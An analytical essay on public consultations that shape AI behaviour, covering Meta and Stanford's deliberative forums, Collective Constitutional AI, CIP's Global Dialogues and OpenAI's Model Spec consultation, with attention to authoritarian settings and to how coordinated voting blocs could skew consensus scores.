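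Support for giving platform owners access to video from these private spaces rose from 59% to 71%. Participants were less willing to punish people, with only 43% wanting to remove spaces with repeated bullying and 45% wanting to ban their creators from making more. The lab presents video access as a choice between privacy and protection from other users, but under an authoritarian government the police can also demand the recordings from the company. The published results pool all 32 countries, so they do not show whether people who live with that risk were warier of giving owners this access.

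### How the 2024 forum worked

The organisers recruited a separate sample in each of the five countries. Participants talked only to people from their own country, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab treats the forum as five independent deliberations. The briefing listed the benefits and drawbacks of the proposals. Apart from the moderation, the event followed the usual deliberative poll format.

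Software moderated the discussions. It kept a queue of speakers, cut off long speeches and privately prompted quiet people to talk. It also displayed arguments that the organisers had vetted in advance, and suggested any that a group had neglected. Using software removes the risk that a human moderator will show disapproval of dissenters or report them to the local authorities. In São Tomé, human facilitators had largely determined what their groups concluded. With software, though, whoever writes the list of arguments can influence every group at once.

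The format seems to work about as well as meeting in person. Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person or by video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. An experiment in Nepal, where the technical difficulties were greater, had mostly similar results.

### What participants wanted from AI agents

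The nineteen proposals dealt with how an agent should treat its user. CDDRL summarises the preferences for the five countries together:

- Participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers their past behaviour. They liked this better than having memory on by default or being asked only once.
- They wanted agents to be open about the tasks they carry out, and were uncomfortable with agents that acted alone without telling them.
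- They wanted some education about AI before using it, and a warning when an agent was picking up on their emotions and responding in a human-like way.
- They preferred agents that ask clarifying questions before answering.
- They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it.

Companies can use these answers when designing products. For example, participants preferred that memory stay off until the user turns it on, rather than stay on until the user finds the setting to turn it off.

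Summaries of the memory result differ on whether public support depends on transparency and control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports support for memory "especially if" users have both, while Meta's own page reports support "as long as" they do. Meta's wording is stricter, because a company that dropped the controls could still claim some public backing under Stanford's wording but not under Meta's.

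### Why enthusiasm rose

Participants also reported whether AI had a positive impact on their everyday life, work and personal life. In its report on the November 2025 forum on wearables, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab combines the three answers into one figure and compares ten national samples.

| Year | Country | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% | +11.8 |
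| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% | +1.1 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | +8.8 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | +4.1 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% | +9.0 |

The Saudi and Turkish results are not unusual. Participants in Brazil and Nigeria, which V-Dem classifies as democracies, were at least as positive about AI before deliberating. Enthusiasm rose in all ten samples, including the pessimistic American sample of 2025. Fear of the government therefore probably does not explain the Saudi and Turkish figures, and something the forums had in common is a better explanation.

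Differences between the countries are also hard to interpret. If each country supplied a fifth of the 887 participants, it had about 177. With groups that small, and perhaps a quarter of people changing their answer, chance could move a national result by about 7 points either way. The Saudi rise is then only slightly larger than chance could explain, and we can't tell whether Turks really shifted more than Saudis did.

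Part of the rise may have happened without anyone changing their mind. In the wearables forum, the share of Americans who thought people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public rose from 59.2% to 67.9%, while the share who gave no opinion fell from 10.7% to 1.7%. Among those with an opinion, support rose only from about 66% to 69%. The same could have happened in Turkey, where about a fifth of people gave Pew no answer about AI. If 12% of the Turkish participants had no opinion at first and 1% had none at the end, support among the rest would have risen from 86.4% to 88.7%, an increase about a fifth as large as the published one.

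The control group of 1,033 people is meant to rule out other causes. If Turks who did not deliberate had also become 4 points more positive that month, deliberation would explain about 8 of the 12 points. The lab's full report on the 2023 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), includes such a comparison, but the table of ten samples covers only people who deliberated. CDDRL reports that the two groups in 2024 started with similar attitudes to AI, so the comparison should be fair.

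Even a clean comparison would not show what about the forum made people keener. Participants learned something, though they still struggled with more technical points, such as why chatbots invent false information. They also used AI more. In Turkey, the share who had ever used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Some had presumably tried it for the first time, and others may have realised that they already had an app that counted as AI. People who try a useful tool often come to like it, which would be a respectable reason for the greater enthusiasm.

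The briefing may also have influenced participants' answers. Meta develops the material with Stanford's lab and other outside experts, so a company with products to promote helps write what participants read. Participants became more likely to agree that agents save companies time and make people more creative, and less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. All three changes suit a company that is building proactive agents. But participants also became less likely to believe that AI would reduce loneliness, which does not suit a company that offers chatbots as companions.

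Politeness towards Meta as the host may have made participants' answers slightly more favourable, and Meta had a use for favourable results. The first takeaway in its *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) was that most participants in each country saw a positive impact from AI. By the lab's figures, most American participants did so only after deliberating. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People*, a commentary in the advertising trade press, concluded that companies could gain from teaching consumers about AI through advertising campaigns.

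Meta sells AI glasses, yet at the November 2025 forum, opposition among American participants to glasses that constantly monitor their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 55% to 73%. Participants who were just being polite, or whom the briefing had won over, would hardly have moved that way, so the forums do not simply manufacture approval. I would trust participants' choices between specific proposals, where they rejected options a company might like, much more than the general measure of enthusiasm.

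### What the agenda left out

Teams inside Meta choose the topics, which by Meta's criteria should be significant, difficult and broader than a single product. Neither Meta nor CDDRL names the people who wrote the nineteen proposals, and participants could rate the proposals but not add their own.

The forum also came too late to influence whether Saudis would get Meta's chatbot, though participants were helping to decide what it should be like. In July 2024, three months before the forum, Meta (2024) had listed Saudi Arabia among the countries where Meta AI was "coming soon", and Meta (2025) announced the Middle Eastern launch in February 2025.

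CDDRL's summary of the proposals does not mention government access to data, political speech, religion or censorship. A short summary could leave a proposal out, but the guiding questions were about personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact, which gave participants little reason to raise those subjects. Meta was familiar with them, since its *Human rights report* (2025) has sections on freedom of expression, privacy and freedom of association.

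The Saudi and Turkish states have no known position on whether an agent should ask clarifying questions, so participants had little reason to hide their views. For the same reason, the forum is not evidence that a deliberative poll can get honest answers in Saudi Arabia about whether a chatbot should help someone criticise the king. Zeguo's poll on building projects had the same limitation.

Some of the seemingly harmless proposals also have political implications. An agent that remembers conversations creates a record, and a Saudi might be happy for Meta to keep it but not for the police to read it. Support for a proposal that mentions only the company doesn't show whether people would accept police access. Participants also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. To one person that may mean an agent that understands Gulf Arabic and knows when Ramadan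 is. A ministry could cite the same result to demand an agent that avoids religious doubt, and the percentage in favour would not show which of these participants wanted.

Meta's later forum on wearables asked who should decide how people may use AI glasses, and governments were one of the options. After deliberating, 39% of Americans supported government rules for public places and 46% opposed them. Some said, apparently unprompted, that they feared the government would use people's footage for surveillance. Indian participants saw a significant role for governments, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy, so it is at least possible to ask the question in such a country. The answer would be much harder to interpret in Saudi Arabia, because a majority might support government control out of conviction, caution or both.

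The list of deliberations that Gelauff and colleagues compiled suggests that Meta is not unusual in this. Organisers have used the platform to discuss Chile's constitution, Canada's foreign policy and democratic reform in the United States, but energy and climate change in Hong Kong and waste in Tunisia. The topics are politically safer where elections are worse, though each organiser may have had good local reasons for the choice.

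### Who took part, and who could hear them

Meta and Stanford describe the samples as representative of each country's population. In its summary, CDDRL claims this specifically for gender, and otherwise notes that participants varied in age, education and place of residence. The people who deliberated resembled the control group, but this doesn't show that the samples were representative, because both groups could differ from the country's population in the same way.

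The participants probably differed from the wider population. Nearly 70% of the Turkish participants had used AI before the forum, whereas a few months later only 19% of Turks told Pew they had heard a lot about it. The two questions differ, but a forum held by video call is likely to attract people who are comfortable online. Meta offers devices, internet access and childcare to participants who need them, but this does more for people who can't afford to take part than for people who aren't interested. More than a third of Saudi Arabia's residents are foreigners, and discussions in Arabic would have been of little use to many of them. Zeguo's first poll also left out its migrant workers.

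In the small groups, participants spoke on video to about ten strangers from their own country. The platform keeps recordings and transcripts attributed to individual speakers, and one researcher has matched them with the speakers' survey answers. This is valuable for research, but it exposes participants more than an anonymous questionnaire would. Saudi courts have imprisoned people for social media posts, so a careful Saudi participant could discuss notification settings freely but avoid mentioning the police. Stanford holds the records, not the Saudi government, but that would reassure only participants who knew and believed it.

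A researcher could therefore infer very little if the Saudi transcripts contained no comments about the state. These concerns don't make the answers on memory or transparency suspect.

### What Meta did with the answers

Meta names no product that changed because of the 2024 forum, but it credits its earlier metaverse forum with a direct role in "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in its public virtual worlds. That forum asked about public worlds, though it was mainly about private ones.

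The fullest account of the 2023 forum on chatbots is an earlier version of Meta's page *Community Forums*, which survives in an unofficial copy from September 2025. According to the page, participants influenced how chatbots remember conversations, how Meta notifies users that they are dealing with AI, and a decision to give agents a more neutral manner by default. These effects are plausible, but Meta might well have added notifications anyway, and outsiders cannot check what its designers would have done without the forum.

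The 2023 forum had more reported influence than the 2024 forum. By 2024, Meta had already made many of its basic choices about chatbots, and the participants' answers mostly endorsed the direction it had taken. The difference is probably not because all four countries in the 2023 forum were democracies, since the 2024 forum also included two democracies.

Meta's claims about the 2024 results also grew over time. In the September 2025 copy of the page, Meta wrote that participants had "explored themes" such as optimism about AI in the Global South. By March 2026, it wrote that the results suggested "the public in these regions supports a vision for personalized AI", and linked them to "personal superintelligence". The page still mentions guardrails. But the forum had asked participants how agents should personalise, which is a poor way to find out whether people share a company's vision, and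 as far as the summaries show, nobody had asked them about superintelligence.

A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies after the 2023 forum that "the commitment is very real", but a commitment to listen still leaves the decision with the company. *Democratising AI* (2023), co-written by Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who observed the metaverse forum, points to a stronger option. Companies can delegate a decision to a representative group of the people it affects, and may want to when different interests pull them in opposite directions. The paper cites Meta's early forums as pilots of such methods, but Meta has convened representative groups without delegating decisions to them. Zeguo's Party secretary gave up more control by promising beforehand to build what his sample ranked highest.

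### Who can dispute the result

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab both runs the forums and publishes the results, and the Behavioural Insights Team, which designed and delivered the 2023 forum for Meta, has called the method promising. Outside checks have begun to appear. The lab reports that Meta is supporting independent researchers who will analyse the data and publish their findings. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions spread in discussion, already uses data from the 2022 and 2023 forums.

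Participants may also be able to object. Stanford's lab promised to hold calls with people from every forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. A Turkish participant who had supported memory only with strict controls could use such a call to say that she had not voted for "a vision for personalized AI". How useful the calls are depends on whether anyone publishes the objections, and the announcement does not mention publication.

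One of the more pointed criticisms came from Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab that had been running forums with Meta for almost three years. After press reports on Meta's internal guidelines for its AI, Siu (2025) wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of people often decides such rules "behind closed doors".

In November 2025 Meta moved to India and the United States, a choice it does not explain in its account of the industry-wide forum. Both are very large markets with politicians who could regulate the companies involved. Microsoft, Oracle and the other partners heard from people in one democracy and one electoral autocracy. Neither of that month's forums included a country like Saudi Arabia, where people do not elect a national government.

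## Collective Constitutional AI, Global Dialogues and OpenAI's Model Spec consultation

People in Meta's forums could only rate proposals that others had written. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) and Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, let members of the public write proposals as well as rate them, then trained a model on the most popular ones. Huang, Liao and colleagues write in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

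### How Americans wrote a constitution

The survey firm PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers could not balance the sample by race because they depended on the firm's demographic data. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The same filter would probably exclude a much larger share of people in a country like Turkey. Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching and more time wherever the public knows little about AI.

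Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements (agree, disagree or pass) and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples because people in earlier trials without examples had been confused about what to write. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements, about a quarter, remained after moderation. The organisers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. That was a sensible technical reason, but it meant that participants could influence only what a list of principles can change. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer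 and colleagues (2026) argue that the public should have a say at every stage of building an AI system, starting with whether to build it for a given use.

### Scoring agreement across groups

If the organisers had simply counted votes, a large group could have outvoted a small one on every statement. Polis instead looks for people who vote alike. It places each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, then divides the map into clusters, called opinion groups. Here it found two, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.)

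Each statement then receives a group-aware consensus score, which is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

score = (share agreeing in group 1) × (share agreeing in group 2) × … for every group

A score of 1 means everyone in every group agrees, and 0 means at least one group has nobody who agrees. Scores averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.96.

Anthropic's own constitution for Claude contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They matched the number to make the two constitutions comparable and to reduce the risk that training would fail. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, roughly what a statement gets if 85% of each group agrees with it.

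Chance helped decide which statements near that cutoff were included. If participants had spread their votes evenly over the 275 statements, each would have received about 139 votes, only about 49 of them from the smaller group. A score of 0.72 would then have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. A statement that scored 0.70 may have had as much real support as one that scored 0.75, but only the second was included.

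Three people merged similar statements by hand, and the organisers reworded the merged statements as instructions that a model could use to choose between two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The organisers did not ask participants how to rank the principles, so the model had to resolve any conflicts between them.

### What the public's model did differently

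Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters scored Anthropic's version slightly higher for harmlessness, though the difference was barely statistically significant and the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness". On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories, by a comparatively large margin on disability.

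The public's model also handled some controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined political questions more often, so its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group, from very liberal to very conservative. The public had asked for an impartial model and may have got one whose answers matched its opinions less.

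These results show that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less capable. They are weaker evidence that public input reduces bias, because the organisers trained only one model on each constitution. The organisers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

Anthropic's more recent work with CIP has been about testing. CIP's review of 2025 describes joint projects with Anthropic and the Indian company Karya to evaluate AI advice on law and farming in India, but mentions no second public constitution. Farmers' experience of bad advice may help improve a model, but these projects don't ask anyone to write its principles. Claude's constitution has also become a different sort of document. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes it as emphasising character and virtue, and a list of 95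 separate ideas would not easily fit into such a document.

### How 100 accounts could veto a statement

The group-aware score protects minorities by making their disagreement count heavily, but an organised bloc can exploit this. Suppose 80% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement, giving it a score of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If someone then adds 100 coordinated accounts, which Polis treats as a third group, and only 2% of them agree, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.02, or about 0.01.

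The table uses the paper's group sizes to compare this with other outcomes.

| Who votes | Group-aware score | Share of all voters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| The two original groups | 0.56 | 76% |
| Plus 100 accounts, 2% agreeing, as a third group | 0.01 | 70% |
| Plus 100 accounts, 2% agreeing, absorbed into the smaller group | 0.45 | 70% |
| Plus 100 accounts, all agreeing, as a third group | 0.56 | 78% |

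In a plain count, the bloc would lower support by only 6 points and the statement would still have a large majority, but with the group-aware score, 8% of the voters can defeat it.

A score of 0.56 would have missed Anthropic's cut-off anyway, but the bloc could also disqualify far more popular statements. A statement with 95% and 90% support in two groups would score 0.86 and comfortably qualify. A third group with 2% agreement would reduce that score to 0.02, and even one with 80% agreement would reduce it to 0.68. The drop to 0.68 might not disqualify the statement, because the cut-off depended on rank and an extra group would lower other scores too. But a bloc that agreed strongly with every statement except its target would still push the target down the ranking.

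The last row of the table shows, however, that a separate bloc cannot raise a statement's score, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. It can help the statements it favours only indirectly, by lowering the scores of those ranked above them.

The attack also fails if Polis does not put the bloc in a group of its own. Disagreeing about one statement would probably not be enough to form a separate group, since Polis clusters people by their votes on everything they have seen. The accounts would need to vote like each other, and unlike everyone else, on many statements. Someone who controls all 100 could easily arrange that, though the pattern might also expose them.

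The score would be the same if the 100 accounts belonged to members of a persecuted religion who had good reason to object. A rule that ignored small groups would defeat the bloc but also silence this minority. The weighting in this formula is a political choice, because it can give 100 people as much influence on the score as 708. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the public should decide how much weight each group receives, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts.

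### Keeping the bloc out

The best protection against fake accounts is to control who can vote. Anyone with the link can join an open Polis vote, so one person with 100 email addresses might be able to sway the result. Collective Constitutional AI recruited participants through PureSpectrum, so fake accounts would have had to get through that recruitment first.

Checking identities, for example with official documents or a payment account in the participant's name, makes it harder for one person to vote 100 times, but it doesn't stop 100 real people from agreeing in advance how to vote. Random selection limits such a bloc's influence because its members can't choose to be in the sample. If 100 members of a bloc join a panel of 100,000 people and the organiser draws 1,000, on average one of them will be selected. To get 100 people into the sample, the bloc would need about 10,000 members on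 the panel.

Random selection isn't enough without identity checks, because one person could register those 10,000 accounts. Identity checks alone would still let every member of the bloc take part.

The organisers also published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can look for a cluster of nearly identical voting records and recalculate the scores without it. This could expose a clumsy attack, but it could not prove that a suspicious group was fake.

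Another option is to define the groups in advance. CIP did this in 2025, when it asked roughly 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what would count as political bias in an AI system. CIP reports more than 70% consensus across the groups and says the process produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. A bloc cannot create a fourth group in this design, but its members could claim to be conservative and try to take over that group, which takes more accounts if the group is large.

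### Who answers the Global Dialogues

The Global Dialogues are CIP's attempt to consult people worldwide. CIP held six in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants in over 70 countries. Participants answer questions, write their own views and vote on those of others, with AI translating between them. CIP says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate, but it does not name any decision that the results changed.

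The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) calls the Global Dialogues "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI, but says in its account of Round 9 that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. That round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. They joined through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. Participants needed reliable internet access and were disproportionately urban, and 67% were under 35, compared with well under half of the world's adults.

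The account does not break down the 69 countries' participants by country or type of government, so readers can't tell how many came from authoritarian states or which of those states were missing. V-Dem counts 87 democracies, so in principle all 69 countries could have been democracies, though they almost certainly were not. Any country where Prolific cannot recruit or pay people would be missing entirely.

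If the sample had matched the world's population, about 820 of the 1,103 participants would have lived in countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies, or about 600 in countries that the EIU classes as authoritarian or hybrid regimes. About 190 would have lived in China.

CIP measures how well each round's participants match the world's population with a Global Representativeness Index, which it says it publishes every time. A single score is not enough here because, depending on what the index counts, balancing age and gender could raise the score even if the sample included nobody from Russia or Iran. A table of participants by country would show whether such countries were represented, and would be easy to publish.

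Round 9 asked about AI and democracy, so the missing breakdown matters more than it would for a question about a chatbot's tone. Almost half of the participants (48.7%) said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. The pooled figure combines people who may have given this answer for different reasons. A Danish participant may be bored by local politics, while a Vietnamese participant may be describing a constitution that gives them little say.

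Participants mostly preferred AI that helps them decide over AI that decides for them. Given a choice of ways to handle community decisions, 49.7% picked an AI that explains the issues and leaves the decision to people. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, and 8.4% wanted another person to. 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it were more accurate than people.

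Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. In 2025 CIP had reported 58% agreement with a similar statement about local representatives. Opinion may have turned against AI, but the word "local" and a different mix of participants could also explain the drop. It would help to know how people without fairly elected representatives understood the statement.

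CIP's independence has limits too. Its funders in 2025 included Google.org, and its listed partners included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft Research and Prolific itself. This doesn't show that anyone influenced a question, but CIP chooses the topics with help from invited experts, and it has commercial partners with an interest in the answers.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people.

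The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI counts more than 50 countries of origin. The appendix has an unlabelled list of 42 countries, including China, Iran, Russia and Syria. The list is far too long to show countries of residence, so it presumably shows where some participants came from. The countries of residence that OpenAI names include India but not China, Iran or Russia. Emigrants may be able to speak more freely than people at home, but they are not a representative sample of those who stayed.

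Each participant in OpenAI's Model Spec consultation saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose requests where people might reasonably disagree about the right response. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec, and ranking answers is much easier than commenting on a legal text. It also reveals what people want in a particular case instead of whether they like a word such as "fairness". However, the organiser controls the requests and the answers.

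OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If this means agreement on which of two answers was better, random ranking would have matched people about 50% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already been trained on human preferences, which probably influenced how it applied the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

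The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used a researcher and an automated system to turn these disagreements into proposed changes, then reviewed the proposals internally. It considered changes to its most basic rules less likely to pass.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary from an AI vendor, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content, which the new text replaced with content written for a broad or unspecified audience, making clear that this applied to any topic, politician or party. The ban on manipulating people by exploiting their particular characteristics remained. So a user could ask for an essay attacking a named president if it was for general readers. The revision clarified the existing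 rule more than it changed it, but it matters a good deal to people whose president does not tolerate such essays.

OpenAI turned down two other requests:

- Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual political targeting on a large scale.
- A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the aim but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

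The first refusal is a hard case for anyone who thinks a company should simply do what the public asks. Participants judged each request separately, so they had no reason to consider what a government could do with a million tailored messages. People in authoritarian states might suffer most from such a tool. But OpenAI alone decided that this risk outweighed the participants' preference, and participants had no way to appeal. If OpenAI had explained the risk and asked them again, it would have learned whether they still disagreed.

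OpenAI also did not show participants the final wording. It admits this and adds that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. It did publish the participants' answers, so researchers can test whether another model would have found the same disagreements.

### After the October 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also changed some defaults and dropped much of the Spec's detailed advice on style.

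OpenAI probably kept the substance of the clause on political content. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice, with the same absolute prohibitions and essentially the same order of authority. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that models should still be objective by default and that users can still ask for a particular viewpoint, which is consistent with a rule that lets users request a one-sided essay. This evidence is indirect, and only the clause's wording would show whether OpenAI kept the 2025 change intact.

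The refusal of tailored political content has clearer support. OpenAI's rules on political campaigning forbid campaign messages for distribution that are tailored to individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each one first.

OpenAI never promised to keep any change from the consultation for a set time, so it could drop one in a rewrite without breaking a promise. In Moscow, parents could hold officials to an earlier vote on school holidays because everyone knew what the vote had decided. The consultation's participants, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, ranked answers but never saw the resulting clause, so they would find it much harder to notice its removal. OpenAI could help them by marking which passages came from public input and explaining any later changes.

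A clause in the Model Spec also does not guarantee that the models will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". One way to check whether the 2025 consultation made a difference is therefore to ask ChatGPT for that essay on a named president in several languages.

### If the state controls the platform, the panel or the identity check

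All three organisers worked with private companies that participants' governments did not control. The same methods would be much less safe in a country where any of those companies answered to the state.

A panel firm decides whom to invite, so one that reported to a ministry could leave out people from a restive region and still match the population by age, gender and income. Nobody can check whether a sample is balanced on traits the firm doesn't measure, such as race in PureSpectrum's case.

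The state could also supply the bloc. An official identity system keeps out a foreign group with 100 fake accounts, but the government that runs it can create 100 convincing identities or tell 100 civil servants how to vote. Hungary's government needed millions of replies to make Voks 2025 look impressive, whereas a government might need only 100 to block the statement "The AI should help users criticise officials" on Polis. It would not have to falsify any votes, and anyone who recalculated the published scores would find them correct.

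Fear would do more damage than fake accounts, because it removes the protection for minorities. Suppose 90% of one group of 700 people agree that a chatbot should always present the government's view first, but only 20% of another group of 300 do. If everyone votes honestly and Polis separates the two groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the statement fails. If the 300 are afraid and vote like the rest, Polis cannot identify them as a group. It may still find two groups that differ about something harmless, such as the chatbot's tone, and 90% of each would support the statement. The score would then be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, high enough for the statement to enter the constitution.

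The 300 would have good reason to be afraid. Polis groups people by how they vote, and if the identity system can match votes to names, the smaller opinion group is a list of dissidents. Removing the names offers limited protection, because with 275 statements and three possible answers to each, hardly any two people will have the same record. An official who knew how someone voted on a few statements might be able to find the rest of that person's votes.

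Organisers can reduce this risk by having one body confirm that a person is eligible and issue a single-use code, while another runs the vote and sees only the code. This works as long as the two bodies do not share their records, but participants would have little reason to believe this if both answered to the same ministry.

OpenAI's method would be even easier to control. In China, for example, chatbot rules would probably keep criticism of the Party out of all four answers, so the rankings could not show that anyone wanted it.

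A foreign organiser can avoid state-controlled firms by hosting the platform abroad and recruiting through an international service, as CIP does. It then hears mainly from people who are young, online and willing to use a foreign website, and the government can block the site. Defining the groups in advance would not help either. CIP could recruit American conservatives because they can identify themselves openly, but supporters of a banned party cannot safely do so.

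## Whether a consultation can be legitimate without elections

Suppose a company avoids every problem a hostile state can create. It draws a fair sample of Saudis, they all answer honestly, and nobody manipulates the count. Other Saudis could still ask why they should accept the result. The answer depends on what the company claims about the consultation.

The modest claim is that the consultation informed a decision. To support it, the organiser has to show that it learned what people thought and took their views into account. The strong claim is that the consultation authorised the decision, so even people who dislike the outcome ought to accept it. This would require participants to have real power to decide, including the power to refuse, and some right to act for everyone who didn't take part.

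| Consultation | What it changed | What participants could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Zeguo, 2005 | The township built the twelve highest-rated projects | Add a project, or enforce the promise in court |
| Moscow school holidays, 2014 | The department dropped its plan for a single calendar | Choose the question, or bind the department by law |
| Meta's forum on AI agents, 2024 | No product that Meta has named | Add a proposal |
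| Voks 2025 | Nothing, because Orbán had already adopted the policy | Verify the count |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | The wording of a clause on political content | See or reject the final text |

The modest claim is defensible for Zeguo, Moscow's school vote and OpenAI. None of the five consultations clearly supports the strong claim, although Orbán made it. Meta came close to making it when it claimed public support for its vision of personalised AI. Scholars disagree about whether any consultation could support the strong claim where people cannot vote the organiser out.

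### Participation in place of opposition

The political scientist Garry Rodan doubts that such exercises give people any power. In his book on Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, he argues that new forms of participation have done more to limit political conflict than to open it up. *Participation without Democracy*, New Mandala's review of the book, describes how Singapore's government appoints some members of parliament for their expertise or to speak for particular groups, which might otherwise have moved towards the opposition. The government also collects opinions through permanent feedback channels and occasional mass "conversations", but it mostly sets the agenda itself and does not have to act on what it hears. People take part as individuals helping to solve a technical problem, so they have little opportunity to organise around a rival programme.

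On this view, a consultation without the power to contest is worse than none, because it gives people no control and lets rulers tell anyone who objects later that the public has already been asked. Moscow fits this description closely. The deputy mayor behind Active Citizen was pleased that the city's platforms had displaced opposition projects, and residents could choose where to honour Luhansk but not whether to honour it. China's price hearings, which drew people away from protest, also fit.

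Other cases fit Rodan's argument less well. Parents in Moscow used the vote on school holidays against the department that had held it, and deputies in Xinhe forced their Party secretary to restore the budget discussions. Both groups were harder to ignore because officials had once consulted them. Rodan could reply that they won only on matters where the rulers could accept losing, which is true of every success in China and Moscow described so far.

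Rodan's argument also applies to some countries with elections. In the Philippines, he finds that the system for giving smaller parties seats in Congress fragments challengers, partly by limiting each party to three seats. The reviewer mainly objects that Rodan does not describe a form of participation that would let people challenge elites effectively. Without that description, it is hard to say what an organiser in Tanzania or Serbia should have done differently.

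### Why everyone else should defer to a panel

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has an objection that applies even to a well-run panel in a democracy. In her essay for the *Daedalus* issue edited by Fishkin and Mansbridge, she considers proposals to let randomly chosen panels make binding decisions. Supporters say such a panel resembles the population and also deliberates better than the population does. Lafont answers that a panel cannot have both advantages at once. Its members resemble the public when they arrive, but the event is meant to change their minds, and the more it does so, the less their views resemble the public's.

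In Butaleja, Uganda, most participants in a consultation thought a text-message flood warning system was important until they discussed it. If the district had dropped the system because they changed their minds, most residents would probably have disagreed with a decision made in their name. The participants may well have been right to worry about the unreliable phone network, but their neighbours would have had to trust them without having heard the discussion.

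Lafont points out that none of the neighbours can know whether they would have changed their minds too if they had been there. Some participants heard the same arguments and still wanted the text messages, and any neighbour might have agreed with them. People can sensibly trust an organisation that shares their values, but a random sample includes people with opposing values, who may be in the majority.

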